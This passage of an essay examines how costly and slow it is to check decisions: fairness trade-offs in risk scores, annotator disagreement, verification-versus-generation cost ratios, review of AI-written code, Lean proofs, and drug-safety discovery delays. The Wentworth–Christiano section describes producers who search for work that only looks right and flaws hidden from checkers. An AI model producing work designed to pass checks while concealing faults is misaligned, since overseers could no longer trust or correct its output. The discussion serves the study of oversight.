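*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities. It considers three conditions. A 30% score should mean a 30% risk in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. No method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

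When we ask what people would think if they knew all the facts, we give the facts to the people reviewing the decision and leave the decider with what she knew at the time. If a judge knew exactly who would reoffend, the fairness conditions would no longer conflict, but she would be making a different decision. ProPublica and Northpointe already had two years of records, and more complete records would not have shown which errors matter most.

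Passing Northpointe's test also isn't enough to show that a tool is fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a lender that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants from the same area default at similar rates, a given score indicates about the same risk of default for both groups. But if Black applicants tend to live in areas with more defaults, the lender can turn away many reliable ones by ignoring everything else about them.

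### Checking the procedure instead of the result

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that people would always disagree about the proper use of some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice. Calling a country democratic praises it, and people rank the parts of democracy, such as majority rule and equality, differently. Gallie believed that such arguments could be reasonable and even improve what people were arguing about. If fair allocation is one of these concepts, a reviewer who waits for everyone to agree on it will never finish. She can still ask the transplant service to state its interpretation, and then check whether it followed that interpretation and answered the objections to it.

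Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, denied that lasting disagreement shows there is no right answer. He often discussed an 1889 New York case, *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The law on wills didn't exclude murderers, but the court rejected his claim because nobody should profit from his own wrong. In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman skill who finds the principles that best fit and justify the existing law. Dworkin thought ordinary judges were looking for the answer Hercules would reach, even if they could never prove they had found it.

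Such a case still counts as contested correctness, because lawyers can know everything about the murder and the will and still disagree. But if Dworkin is right that the case has a right answer, reviewers should still try to check the result. They can examine the judge's written reasons, compare them with earlier decisions and ask whether she would apply the same principle to a less sympathetic party. Appeal judges also fall short of Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, so their ruling is weaker evidence of the right answer than a laboratory test is of a disease.

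In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked whether there is a standard for a fair result apart from the procedure that produces it. Sharing a cake is his example of *perfect procedural justice*, because the fair result is equal slices and making the cutter take the last slice should produce them. A criminal trial is his example of *imperfect procedural justice*, because it should convict only the guilty but can convict an innocent person even if everyone follows the rules. Gambling is his example of *pure procedural justice*. If people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever they end up with is fair, because there is no other standard for who should have the money.

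A reviewer can check the cake by measuring the slices or by checking that the cutter chooses last. With trials, she has to look for wrongful convictions as well as broken rules. With bets, she can only check that the game was fair and that people actually played it. Rawls stressed that they must actually have played, since a distribution of money isn't fair just because fair bets could have led to it. If the transplant list has its authority because a fair procedure produced it, then a hospital that skips the list can't defend itself by saying that a fair procedure might have chosen the same patient.

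A lottery between two patients with equal claims would be pure procedural justice. The allocation system as a whole is harder to classify. Someone who cares mainly about years of life will judge the result by how many years the rules gain or lose. Someone who thinks patients and doctors should settle the rules together, and hospitals should then follow them, will care more about the consultation and the audits. So people can also disagree about whether to check the procedure or the result.

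### When annotators disagree

Machine-learning researchers run into contested correctness when they pay people to label data. They may ask annotators whether a comment is offensive, for example, and then use the answers to train and test a model. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews the field and explains that researchers have traditionally assumed each item has one correct label and treated disagreement as noise. If five annotators split three to two, the majority's answer becomes the ground truth. The paper also describes a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, so carelessness couldn't fully explain it.

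*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting the developer choose whose opinions count. The system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, perhaps with half its seats for women, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description and predicts their votes. It averages the votes in each jury and reports the median of those averages. This makes the developer's choice visible, but it doesn't show which jury is right. The votes are also only predictions, because the real annotators never saw the comment.

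Annotators disagree about AI models' answers too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Their average kappa was 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers compared an AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts with the human labels, the judge scored 0.93 where all five people agreed, 0.80 where a majority did, and 0.755 where the most common answer had only a plurality.

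The paper treats disagreement between annotators as a measure of how difficult an item is. That is reasonable if they disagree because a factual mistake is hard to spot, but they may also disagree because they want different things from a conversation. Either cause can produce the same kappa. A low score for the AI judge is also ambiguous, because the judge may have made a mistake or sided with a sensible minority.

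Newer evaluation methods try to account for minority judgements. If 60% of annotators call a comment offensive, a model that predicts 60% and one that predicts 95% both match the majority label. The *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, is 0 for the first model and 0.7 for the second. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether a model can predict how particular annotators will answer and how often each pair will disagree. It warns that reducing the judges' verdicts to one score hides disagreement, as majority labels do, and recommends recording the spread of their judgements and who they are. These methods show how people disagree, but a model could predict every annotator's answer perfectly and we still might not know whether to delete the comment.

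### A separate flag or a low score

Someone rating decisions for checkability could give contested ones a low score. This is cautious, because a busy manager may read a high score as permission to delegate if the disagreement appears only in a footnote. For example, software could assign kidneys by waiting time, and an auditor could confirm within minutes that each choice followed the rule, even though many patients and doctors reject the rule itself.

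But a low score would also suggest that better evidence could help, and more arrest records would not have settled the disagreement between ProPublica and Northpointe. A separate flag can list the disputed standards with a rating for each, showing differences that a single low score would hide. The kidney decision, for example, is easy to check by waiting time but much harder to check by years of life gained, because reviewers must wait for the outcome and estimate how the other patient would have done with the kidney.

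A decider can also abuse the flag after a bad decision by claiming that critics are using the wrong standard. And raters could end up flagging every decision, since nearly all of them involve values somewhere. Even a code change can make a program faster but harder to read. One remedy is to require anyone who raises the flag to name two standards that people actually hold and show that they lead to different verdicts on the decision.

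Two reviewers who disagree can test whether their dispute is about values by swapping standards. The one who favours years of life judges the kidney decision by waiting time, and the one who favours waiting time judges it by years of life. If they agree whenever they use the same standard, their dispute is about values and flagging the decision as contested is justified. If they still disagree, they may need more evidence or a clearer definition, or they may be inconsistent. Each can check their own consistency by judging the same file again some weeks later.

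A separate flag is better if the rating can't be used without it. Kidney allocation should then appear as "highly checkable by waiting time", with the objection beside it. Whoever has authority over the allocation rules should choose the standard before anyone delegates the decision. Some decisions in a contested field won't need a flag because the competing standards agree on them. For example, both reviewers would have given the 30-year-old the kidney if he had also waited longest.

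## Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of deciding

Even when everyone accepts the same standard, applying it can take more work than making the decision did. The *cost ratio* compares the two:

cost ratio = V(d) / D,

where D is the cost of making the decision and V(d) is the cost of a check that catches a share d of wrong decisions. If an engineer takes five hours to write a code change, and a colleague can catch 80% of faulty changes by reading each for an hour, the ratio is 0.2 at 80% detection.

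The ratio means little without the detection rate. Suppose someone adds two 900-digit numbers and gets one digit wrong. Redoing the whole sum will find the mistake, but it takes as much work as the original, so the ratio is about 1. Redoing 90 columns chosen at random takes roughly a tenth as much work and has a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake. Raters should also record how often the check rejects good decisions, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every mistake without doing any work.

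The sum is one of the examples that the AI researcher Jason Wei gives in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He uses the term *asymmetry of verification* because some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, so its ratio is far below 1. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes a more extreme case. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second.

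Other tasks have ratios above 1. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The diet's ratio is enormous partly because proposing it took so little effort, so raters should record the effort of both checking and deciding, as well as the ratio.

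One product can also have several ratios, depending on what is being checked. Wei says that a team may need years to build a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Checking whether the site leaks private messages requires specialists.

When an AI system makes the decision, D could be the cost of running the system or the cost of having a person decide instead. Using the system's cost shows whether checkers can keep up with it. Using the person's cost shows whether delegation saves any work, since there is little point in delegating a task if checking the result costs as much as doing it by hand.

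### Paying for the check in advance

People can lower the ratio by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a programming problem. Someone has to write these first, but each answer is then quick to check.

Suppose a set of tests takes 40 hours to write and cuts the time needed to review a code change from 60 minutes to 12. The tests save 48 minutes per change, so they make up for the 40 hours after 50 changes. Spread over 500 changes, the writing time adds 4.8 minutes to each, which brings the total checking time to about 17 minutes per change. This assumes that the tests and the shorter review together catch as many faults as the longer review did, and that nobody has to update the tests.

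The method works best when one check can serve many decisions. A transplant service can program its allocation rules once and compare every kidney allocation with them, but a trial of the bison diet would reveal little about the next new diet. Preparation can also help only partly. Wei notes that if the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is useful, but checking would often still take work, presumably because a correct answer may not be on the list.

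### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Plans to delegate difficult work to AI often rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. One argument for this idea comes from computer science. Roughly speaking, the class *NP* contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even when the problem is large. Sudoku, played on grids of any size, is an example. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems have no method that solves them quickly. If they are right, checking is sometimes far easier than solving.

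In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. This is easy to do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

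Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely taller, measuring it may be very hard, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who receives a program too complicated to judge can send it back.

Wentworth answered that this won't protect the customer from a producer who searches for work that only looks right. The check then has to work for every input, because the producer needs only one that gets through. He thinks everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people tend to outsource the tasks that are easiest to check. In his view, reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence,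 hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if making an error meant a death sentence, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

Much of this is a disagreement about the detection rate. A check that catches half of all bad work may take little effort and be enough when the producer can be punished and mistakes can be repaired. A check that catches all bad work, on any input, can take more effort than the work itself. If the checker can send work back, the producer also has to put more effort into making it easy to check.

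Christiano also argues that a checker can have help. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody points out, and AI systems could point them out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same case for ordinary bugs. Another participant in the discussion objected that a team could fix one reported problem after another and still not know whether any were left. That seems right, because confirmed bugs are evidence that the helper finds some faults, but the team still needs to know what share it misses.

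Christiano looked at some results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because a flaw that nobody can easily confirm would also be hard to recognise as a counterexample. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth becomes known anyway. For instance, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, but nobody can settle a claimed flaw in a ten-year research plan that way.

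Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using the things in his house as examples. He expects that if he researched any of them thoroughly, from the refrigerator to the flip-flops, he would usually find a defect that he would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research done by AI systems to be flawed in the same way, because the people ordering it won't know what to look for. One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly shown him good ideas he hadn't noticed.

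Even if Wentworth is right about his refrigerator, building a better one would be much harder for him than finding the defect. Inspecting a refrigerator in a shop for ten minutes takes almost no effort compared with designing one, but it may miss most of what is wrong. A low cost ratio therefore doesn't guarantee a good check.

### When it pays not to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the AI and check the result. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The AI costs nothing to run, while working by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is her *execution efficiency*. This cost is 2.5 when β = 0.5.

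Working by hand gives her 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0. Accepting the AI's work unchecked gives her 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, so she prefers it even though it fails more often.

If she checks, she chooses an effort *s* between 0 and 1, which costs her *s*. She detects an AI error with probability

φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*),

where α is her *verification reliability*, meaning how good she is at finding errors. When she detects one, she redoes the task by hand. This turns a certain failure into a 75% chance of success, which is worth 14 × 0.75 = 10.5, less the 2.5 that the work costs her. Each detected error is therefore worth 8. Since the AI errs 35% of the time, checking gains her 2.8φ − *s* on average.

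She should keep checking until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit, which happens when 5.6α/(1 + 2α*s*)² = 1. With α = 1, her optimal effort is 0.68 and she detects 58% of errors. The table compares her three options and includes her employer's utility. The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30% of her costs.

| What the worker does | Her utility | Chance of success | Employer's utility |
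|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 2.0 | 75% | 6.8 |
| Uses the AI without checking | 3.1 | 65% | 4.9 |
| Uses the AI and checks, with α = 1 | 4.0 | 80% | 8.5 |

Checking costs her 0.68 and working by hand costs 2.5, so the cost ratio is 0.27, and she detects 58% of errors. At full effort she would detect 67%, and the ratio would rise to 0.4. She doesn't use full effort because the extra errors she would catch aren't worth it.

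A worker who is poor at finding errors gains less from each bit of effort. Below a reliability of about 0.18, even the first bit of effort outweighs its benefit, so she rationally checks nothing. Her chance of success is then 65%, compared with 75% if she did the work by hand, and her employer's utility drops from 6.8 to 4.9. Between 0.18 and about 0.47, she does some checking but still succeeds less often than she would by hand. An employer who sees her checking could easily conclude that all is well.

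A better AI system can lower a worker's success rate. Suppose a faster worker has β = 0.8 and a verification reliability of only 0.1. Working by hand gives her 3.5, so she ignores the AI. If the AI's success rate then rises from 65% to 70%, using it unchecked gives her 3.8. She switches, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Employers can respond by training workers to find errors or, if they can observe checking, by paying for it. With a payment of 0.2 per unit of effort, the first worker starts to check at a reliability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. Huang and colleagues chose their numbers to make such effects visible, so the example shows that these effects are possible but doesn't indicate how common they are.

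Huang and colleagues also fit the model to records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. From these figures and the time spent on each case, they infer that checking took 62% as long as reading the case alone and caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. But 39.5% and 36.8% of 38 cases are 15 and 14 successes, so the 9.3% estimate depends on a single case. The calculation is useful mainly as a demonstration of how to use work records to compare the time spent checking with the time spent deciding.

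### Reviewing code written by AI

The code change from the start of this section took five hours to write and one to review. Suppose an AI agent writes it instead, after a developer has spent 15 minutes on instructions. Reviewing it still takes only a fifth as long as writing it by hand would, so the team saves most of the work. But the review now takes four times as long as the instructions. A developer who wrote instructions for a full 40-hour week could produce 160 changes, enough to keep four reviewers busy full time.

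These hours are invented, but companies have had the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company where management had ordered developers to double their output with AI. The number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check.

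AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the merge. If the reviewer's work also grew by 20%, the one-hour review would take 72 minutes and the ratio would rise from 0.2 to 0.24. That increase in the reviewer's work is only a guess, because the measured time includes waiting as well as reading.

The company kept up mainly by having people review less. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, a team that used to produce 100 changes, 11 of them without human review, would now produce 310, about 99 of them without it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Approving without comment takes little time but may also catch fewer problems, so a fall in review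 time alone can't show that the cost ratio has improved.

Other studies suggest that people are reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, though cleaner code could explain some of the drop. AI-written changes were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. It may therefore depend more on who submits the changes than on whether AI wrote them.

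Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests to review, and most saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as part of the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code at a large multinational, warns that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

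AI reviewers could bring the ratio close to zero. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) describes them as costing almost nothing per additional review and giving feedback within seconds or minutes. It predicts that they will help less with bot-submitted changes, which are often large and unfocused.

A team can't tell from price and speed how many faults these reviewers miss, but it can estimate this by planting known faults in some changes, counting how many they catch, and removing the faults before the merge. It should do the same for its human reviewers, and record how often each objects to sound code. The planted faults should resemble real ones, since a reviewer who catches every misspelled variable may still miss a security hole.

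### Proofs in words and proofs in Lean

Mathematical proofs can take a long time to check, even though every step is on the page. In *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), experts checked 200 solutions that AI models wrote to problems from recent mathematics competitions. Even with the official solutions beside them, the experts took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed up to 15 minutes to write a solution. The 500 hours included three rounds of review after the first marking, so a single reading would have taken much less time.

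The careful marking mattered because a reader who sampled only a few steps from each solution could have rated the solutions much too highly. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

AI models can also do this checking, but their detection rates vary widely. On individual steps, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps) of 86.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%, not much better than guessing. Pandit and colleagues explain that the weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught about 14% of the wrong ones. Newer models may well do better, but a checker's record on easy work is a poor guide to its performance on hard work. One specialised model scored 78.3 at finding the first error in an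 older set of problems and 37.3 in this one.

Mathematicians can avoid much of this reading by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and any the author has added. This is true however long the proof is, and whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, so a reader can see whether the author has assumed the hard part.

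The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks like school arithmetic can therefore mean something slightly different. Definitions can also be wrong, and a theorem whose conditions contradict each other is true but doesn't apply to any real case.

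Software has the same problem. Suppose a team wants proof that a new function sorts a list of customers, and its formal statement requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The team also has to state that the output contains the same customers as the input. Even then, the proof covers only what the statement describes. It may not cover how long the function takes, and it can't show that customers wanted alphabetical order.

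Some mistakes in a formal statement show up when people try to prove it. If someone writes down Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets to require positive numbers, the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so nobody can prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the intended one, and the kernel will accept the proof.

With Lean, people therefore only have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. For a long proof of a short theorem, this can be a tiny fraction of the work of reading the proof. Formal verification may save much less work for ordinary software. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that, in practice, writing a formal specification of a program takes at least as much work as writing the program. Tomašev and colleagues call delegation with formal verification "trustless", which is true of the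 proof, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the right one.

That person can test the statement before anyone tries to prove it. For the sorting function, she can write down a few inputs with right and wrong outputs, and confirm that the statement accepts only the right ones. The empty list would fail at once. She can also ask a colleague to write a second formal statement from the same English description, and have Lean check a proof that the two are equivalent. If they can't find a proof, they should compare what each meant. A proof of equivalence is reassuring, though both may have misread the description in the same way.

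## Measuring how long outcomes take to appear

Some checks take little work but a long wait. Pension trustees can look up a fund manager's three-year return in minutes, but only after the three years have passed. A rater could record that wait as "three years", but most decisions need more than one number because some mistakes come to light within weeks and others of the same kind take a decade.

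### Discovery curves

A *discovery curve* plots the share of eventually discovered errors that people had found within a given time after the decision. To draw one, a rater takes a group of old decisions, picks out those that proved wrong, and records how long people took to discover each mistake.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved early, on the basis of surrogates, between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025 the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning to the label. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) follows all 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and counts only withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most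 prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications.

| Study | Drugs affected | A quarter of first problems found by | Half found by | Three quarters found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooghali and colleagues | 36 of 52 | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Downing and colleagues | 71 of 222 | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |

The two studies cover different drugs, but much of the gap probably comes from what they counted, since only 6 of the 52 cancer drugs received a new boxed warning. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study that found half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

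The rater also has to decide which discoveries count against the decision. According to *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, 35 of 37 targeted cancer drugs gained at least one new warning after approval. If any new warning meant that the FDA was wrong to approve the drug, nearly all of these approvals would be mistakes. A withdrawal is much better evidence of a mistaken approval, but withdrawals are rare and usually come later.

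A code change needs at least two curves, because ordinary faults often show up within hours but security holes can stay in a program for years. On a single curve, the many quick discoveries would make security holes look quick to find as well. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) estimates how long 549 vulnerabilities in Google's Android system lasted before Google fixed them. Because the exact date each one entered the code is unknown, the study gives a low and a high estimate, with means of 883 and 1,350 days. Individual lifetimes vary widely, with standard deviations of 790 and 982 days. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives average lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days for vulnerabilities in different collections of open-source software. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting company GitHub, puts the time to detection at about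 four years, though the company cautions that its method probably overstates it.

### Errors that nobody has found yet

An early count of mistakes will usually be too low. If a reviewer had checked each of Downing and colleagues' 222 drugs two and a half years after its approval, she would have found problems with about 18 of them, or 8%. She would have found problems with 16% at 4.2 years, 24% at six years, and 32% by the end of the study, four times the share at the first review.

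She can correct for this by dividing the early count by the share of problems that usually surface by that age. If 100 newer drugs show 8 problems after two and a half years, and a quarter of problems usually surface by then, she should expect about 32 in the end. Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that nobody has reported yet. The estimate is fragile because each extra problem found at this stage adds four to the expected total. It also assumes that problems still surface as quickly as they used to, so if better monitoring finds them sooner, new drugs could look more dangerous than they are.

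The curve can mislead because it includes only errors that somebody has already found. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, report a median of 18 years from a drug's launch to its first withdrawal. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, a commentary on the same data, groups the drugs by launch date and finds that the median delay falls from 37 years for drugs launched before 1961 to 17 for 1961–1975, 6 for 1976–1990 and 3 for 1991–2013. Rawson takes this as a sign that regulators now identify and act on serious risks much faster.

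But the data stop in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 can appear only if regulators withdrew it within eight years. If they withdraw another 2005 drug in 2030, the data will not include it. This makes delays for recent drugs look short even if withdrawals have not become faster.

The cutoff can't explain the whole fall. Drugs launched between 1976 and 1990 had at least 23 years in which to be withdrawn. If we drop every withdrawal that took longer than 23 years from the 1961–1975 group, the quartiles Rawson gives imply a median of at least 10 years for the remaining drugs, well above the 6 years for the 1976–1990 group. Some of the improvement between those two groups is therefore probably real. For the newest group, we can't tell from the published summary how much of the fall reflects faster discovery and how much reflects missing late withdrawals.

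A rater can avoid this bias by following every decision from a given period, including those that still look right. It also helps to record both when evidence of a mistake first appeared and when somebody acted on it. For the drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the median gap between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal was six years. A regulator may be able to shorten that part of the delay without new science.

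### Jaques's time-span of discretion

In the 1950s the psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques used a delay of this kind to measure how much responsibility a job carries. He was advising Glacier Metals, a British manufacturer with recurring disputes over pay, and wanted a single scale for both clerks and directors. His measure, the *time-span of discretion*, was the longest time someone could use slightly poor judgement before their manager noticed.

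Laner, Grossman and Baker tried the method in several industrial plants around San Francisco. Their *Measurement of Responsibility* (1969) repeats his example of a clerk who checks invoices. The manager expects 30 to 35 a day. If the clerk checks 28 or 29, he will have done about 285 after two working weeks instead of at least 300, and the manager may just notice. It could take another week or two before the manager is sure enough to say something, so the time-span is about four weeks. A bigger lapse would show much sooner, because a clerk who checked only 15 a day would be as far behind after one day as the first clerk is after two weeks.

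Managers usually discover such lapses when another department complains about a delay or a customer returns a product, and seldom by inspecting the work. The time-span therefore depends on both the job and who else can notice a lapse, and an employer can shorten it by adding a check.

Jaques had some evidence that he was measuring something real. Time-spans were longer for more senior jobs, and people in very different jobs with similar time-spans named similar amounts as fair pay. Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* reports the same relationship between time-span and fair pay in an experiment at Honeywell. A thesis summarised by the GO Society, which promotes Jaques's ideas, found a correlation of 0.96 between time-span and actual pay at two workplaces. Carraher and Chait's *Level of work and felt fair pay* (1999) tested related parts of his theory on 152 public employees and found that the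 amount of work predicted pay.

None of this shows that time-spans accurately measure how long poor judgement goes unnoticed. Senior people tend to have both longer projects and higher pay, so time-spans would rise with pay even if they were rather inaccurate measures.

Laner and colleagues also found practical problems. When supervisors set tasks one at a time, equally competent analysts measured different time-spans. The amounts people called fair pay varied most among low-level jobs. Workers at Glacier refused to let the method replace bargaining over their wages. In more senior jobs, the time-span depends on the longest task. Jaques described a plant manager with planning tasks of up to five years, while Laner and colleagues found that tasks in the daily running of a plant lasted at most a year and a half. An interviewer who missed the five-year task would understate the time-span by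 70%.

Jaques later made the method quicker by using the date when the task was due instead of the date when poor judgement would come to light. The due date is less useful for rating checkability, because a task can be finished long before its outcome is known.

Despite these faults, Laner and colleagues considered the time-span valuable for managerial jobs, where they knew of no serious rival measure. They also described an alternative that measures the resources an employee can commit before the employee's manager checks how well they are used. This would distinguish a clerk who can waste four weeks of his own time from a manager who can waste four weeks of a whole factory's time.

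### What a delay costs

Economists have recently put feedback delay into a formula for the cost of checking AI systems' work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience,

where the wage and the experience are those of the person who checks. They also use this cost to sort work into four zones.

The formula multiplies the wage by the delay because a checker, though not paid to wait, remains liable for as long as an error could stay hidden. A partner at a venture capital firm may need only a few hours to review an investment, but she has to answer for it until the company succeeds or fails. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can sometimes foresee the outcome, but experts also charge more. If one checker has twice another's experience and three times the wage, she costs 50% more under the formula. Catalini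 and colleagues call this "verification cost disease".

We can test the formula on two decisions with the same delay. Suppose the trustees judge their fund manager after three years, and a regulator judges a cancer drug by how many patients are alive after three years. Comparing the manager's returns with the market's takes two hours. Following 500 patients takes 2,000 hours, at four hours per patient. At $100 an hour, the labour costs $200 for the manager and $200,000 for the drug. If the checkers have the same wage and experience, the formula gives both decisions the same cost, so it can't measure labour.

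It does capture something that labour leaves out. Suppose the fund holds $50 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that the manager is bad enough to lose 1% a year compared with a replacement. A bad manager would cost the fund about $1.5 million over the three years, which makes the expected loss $300,000. Catalini and colleagues are right that the wait can cost far more than the work. But this loss depends on the size of the fund, and the trustees' wages have nothing to do with it. A better estimate adds the two costs:

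expected cost = wage × hours of checking + chance of error × loss per year × years until discovery.

For the fund manager, this gives $300,200. When the delay varies, the last term should be the mean time to discovery. The median doesn't reflect how long the slowest errors take to discover, and those errors may cause most of the loss. The formula also assumes a steady loss, so it fits the losses from a bad fund manager better than those from a single accident.

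### Feedback rounds

Delay also limits how often a decider can learn from a result and try again. A *feedback round* is complete when the decider has made a decision, seen its outcome and had a chance to use that outcome in the next decision. The number of rounds is roughly the time before the decider or its environment changes divided by the feedback delay, rounded down.

The number of rounds of deciding and seeing the results is different from the number of outcomes. A judge who releases 1,000 defendants in one month may have 1,000 outcomes a year later, but she has completed only one round, because she made every decision before seeing any results. If she serves for ten years, she can complete about ten rounds. A board member who funds ten-year programmes and serves for nine years leaves before completing a round.

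AI companies often retire models after a short time. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it from its standard service for developers in January 2026, after 22 months. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers for less than five months, from February to July 2025.

| Feedback delay | Rounds for Claude 3 Opus | Rounds for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | About 670 | About 140 |
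| Three months | 7 | 1 |
| One year | 1 | 0 |
| Three years | 0 | 0 |

If Claude 3 Opus had made a decision on the day of its release, an outcome that takes three years to appear would arrive in March 2027, 14 months after the model's retirement. Any number of rounds calculated from this timing is a maximum, because a round counts only if somebody uses the result, for example to change the model's instructions or limit what it may decide.

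The environment can change even if the decider doesn't. By the time the three-year survival figures for a cancer drug arrive, doctors may have replaced the treatment that the regulator compared the drug with. The figures would still describe the drug, but they might no longer show whether patients should take it.

Evidence about a retired model is most useful when its successor can be tested on the same cases. Suppose an old model merged 1,000 code changes, and 50 of them later proved faulty. The team gives the new model the same files, without the outcomes, and asks which changes it would merge. If it rejects 30 of the 50 faulty changes and 40 of the 950 sound ones, the team has learned something about the new model in an afternoon, using faults that may have taken years to surface. However, the new model may have seen the later repairs in its training data, and the team doesn't know how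 the changes the old model rejected would have performed.

If the old cases can't be reused, the team has to ask whether the cause of a failure is still there. A mistake that came from ambiguous instructions or a faulty database will probably recur if the new model uses the same ones. A mistake that came from the model's own training may or may not recur.

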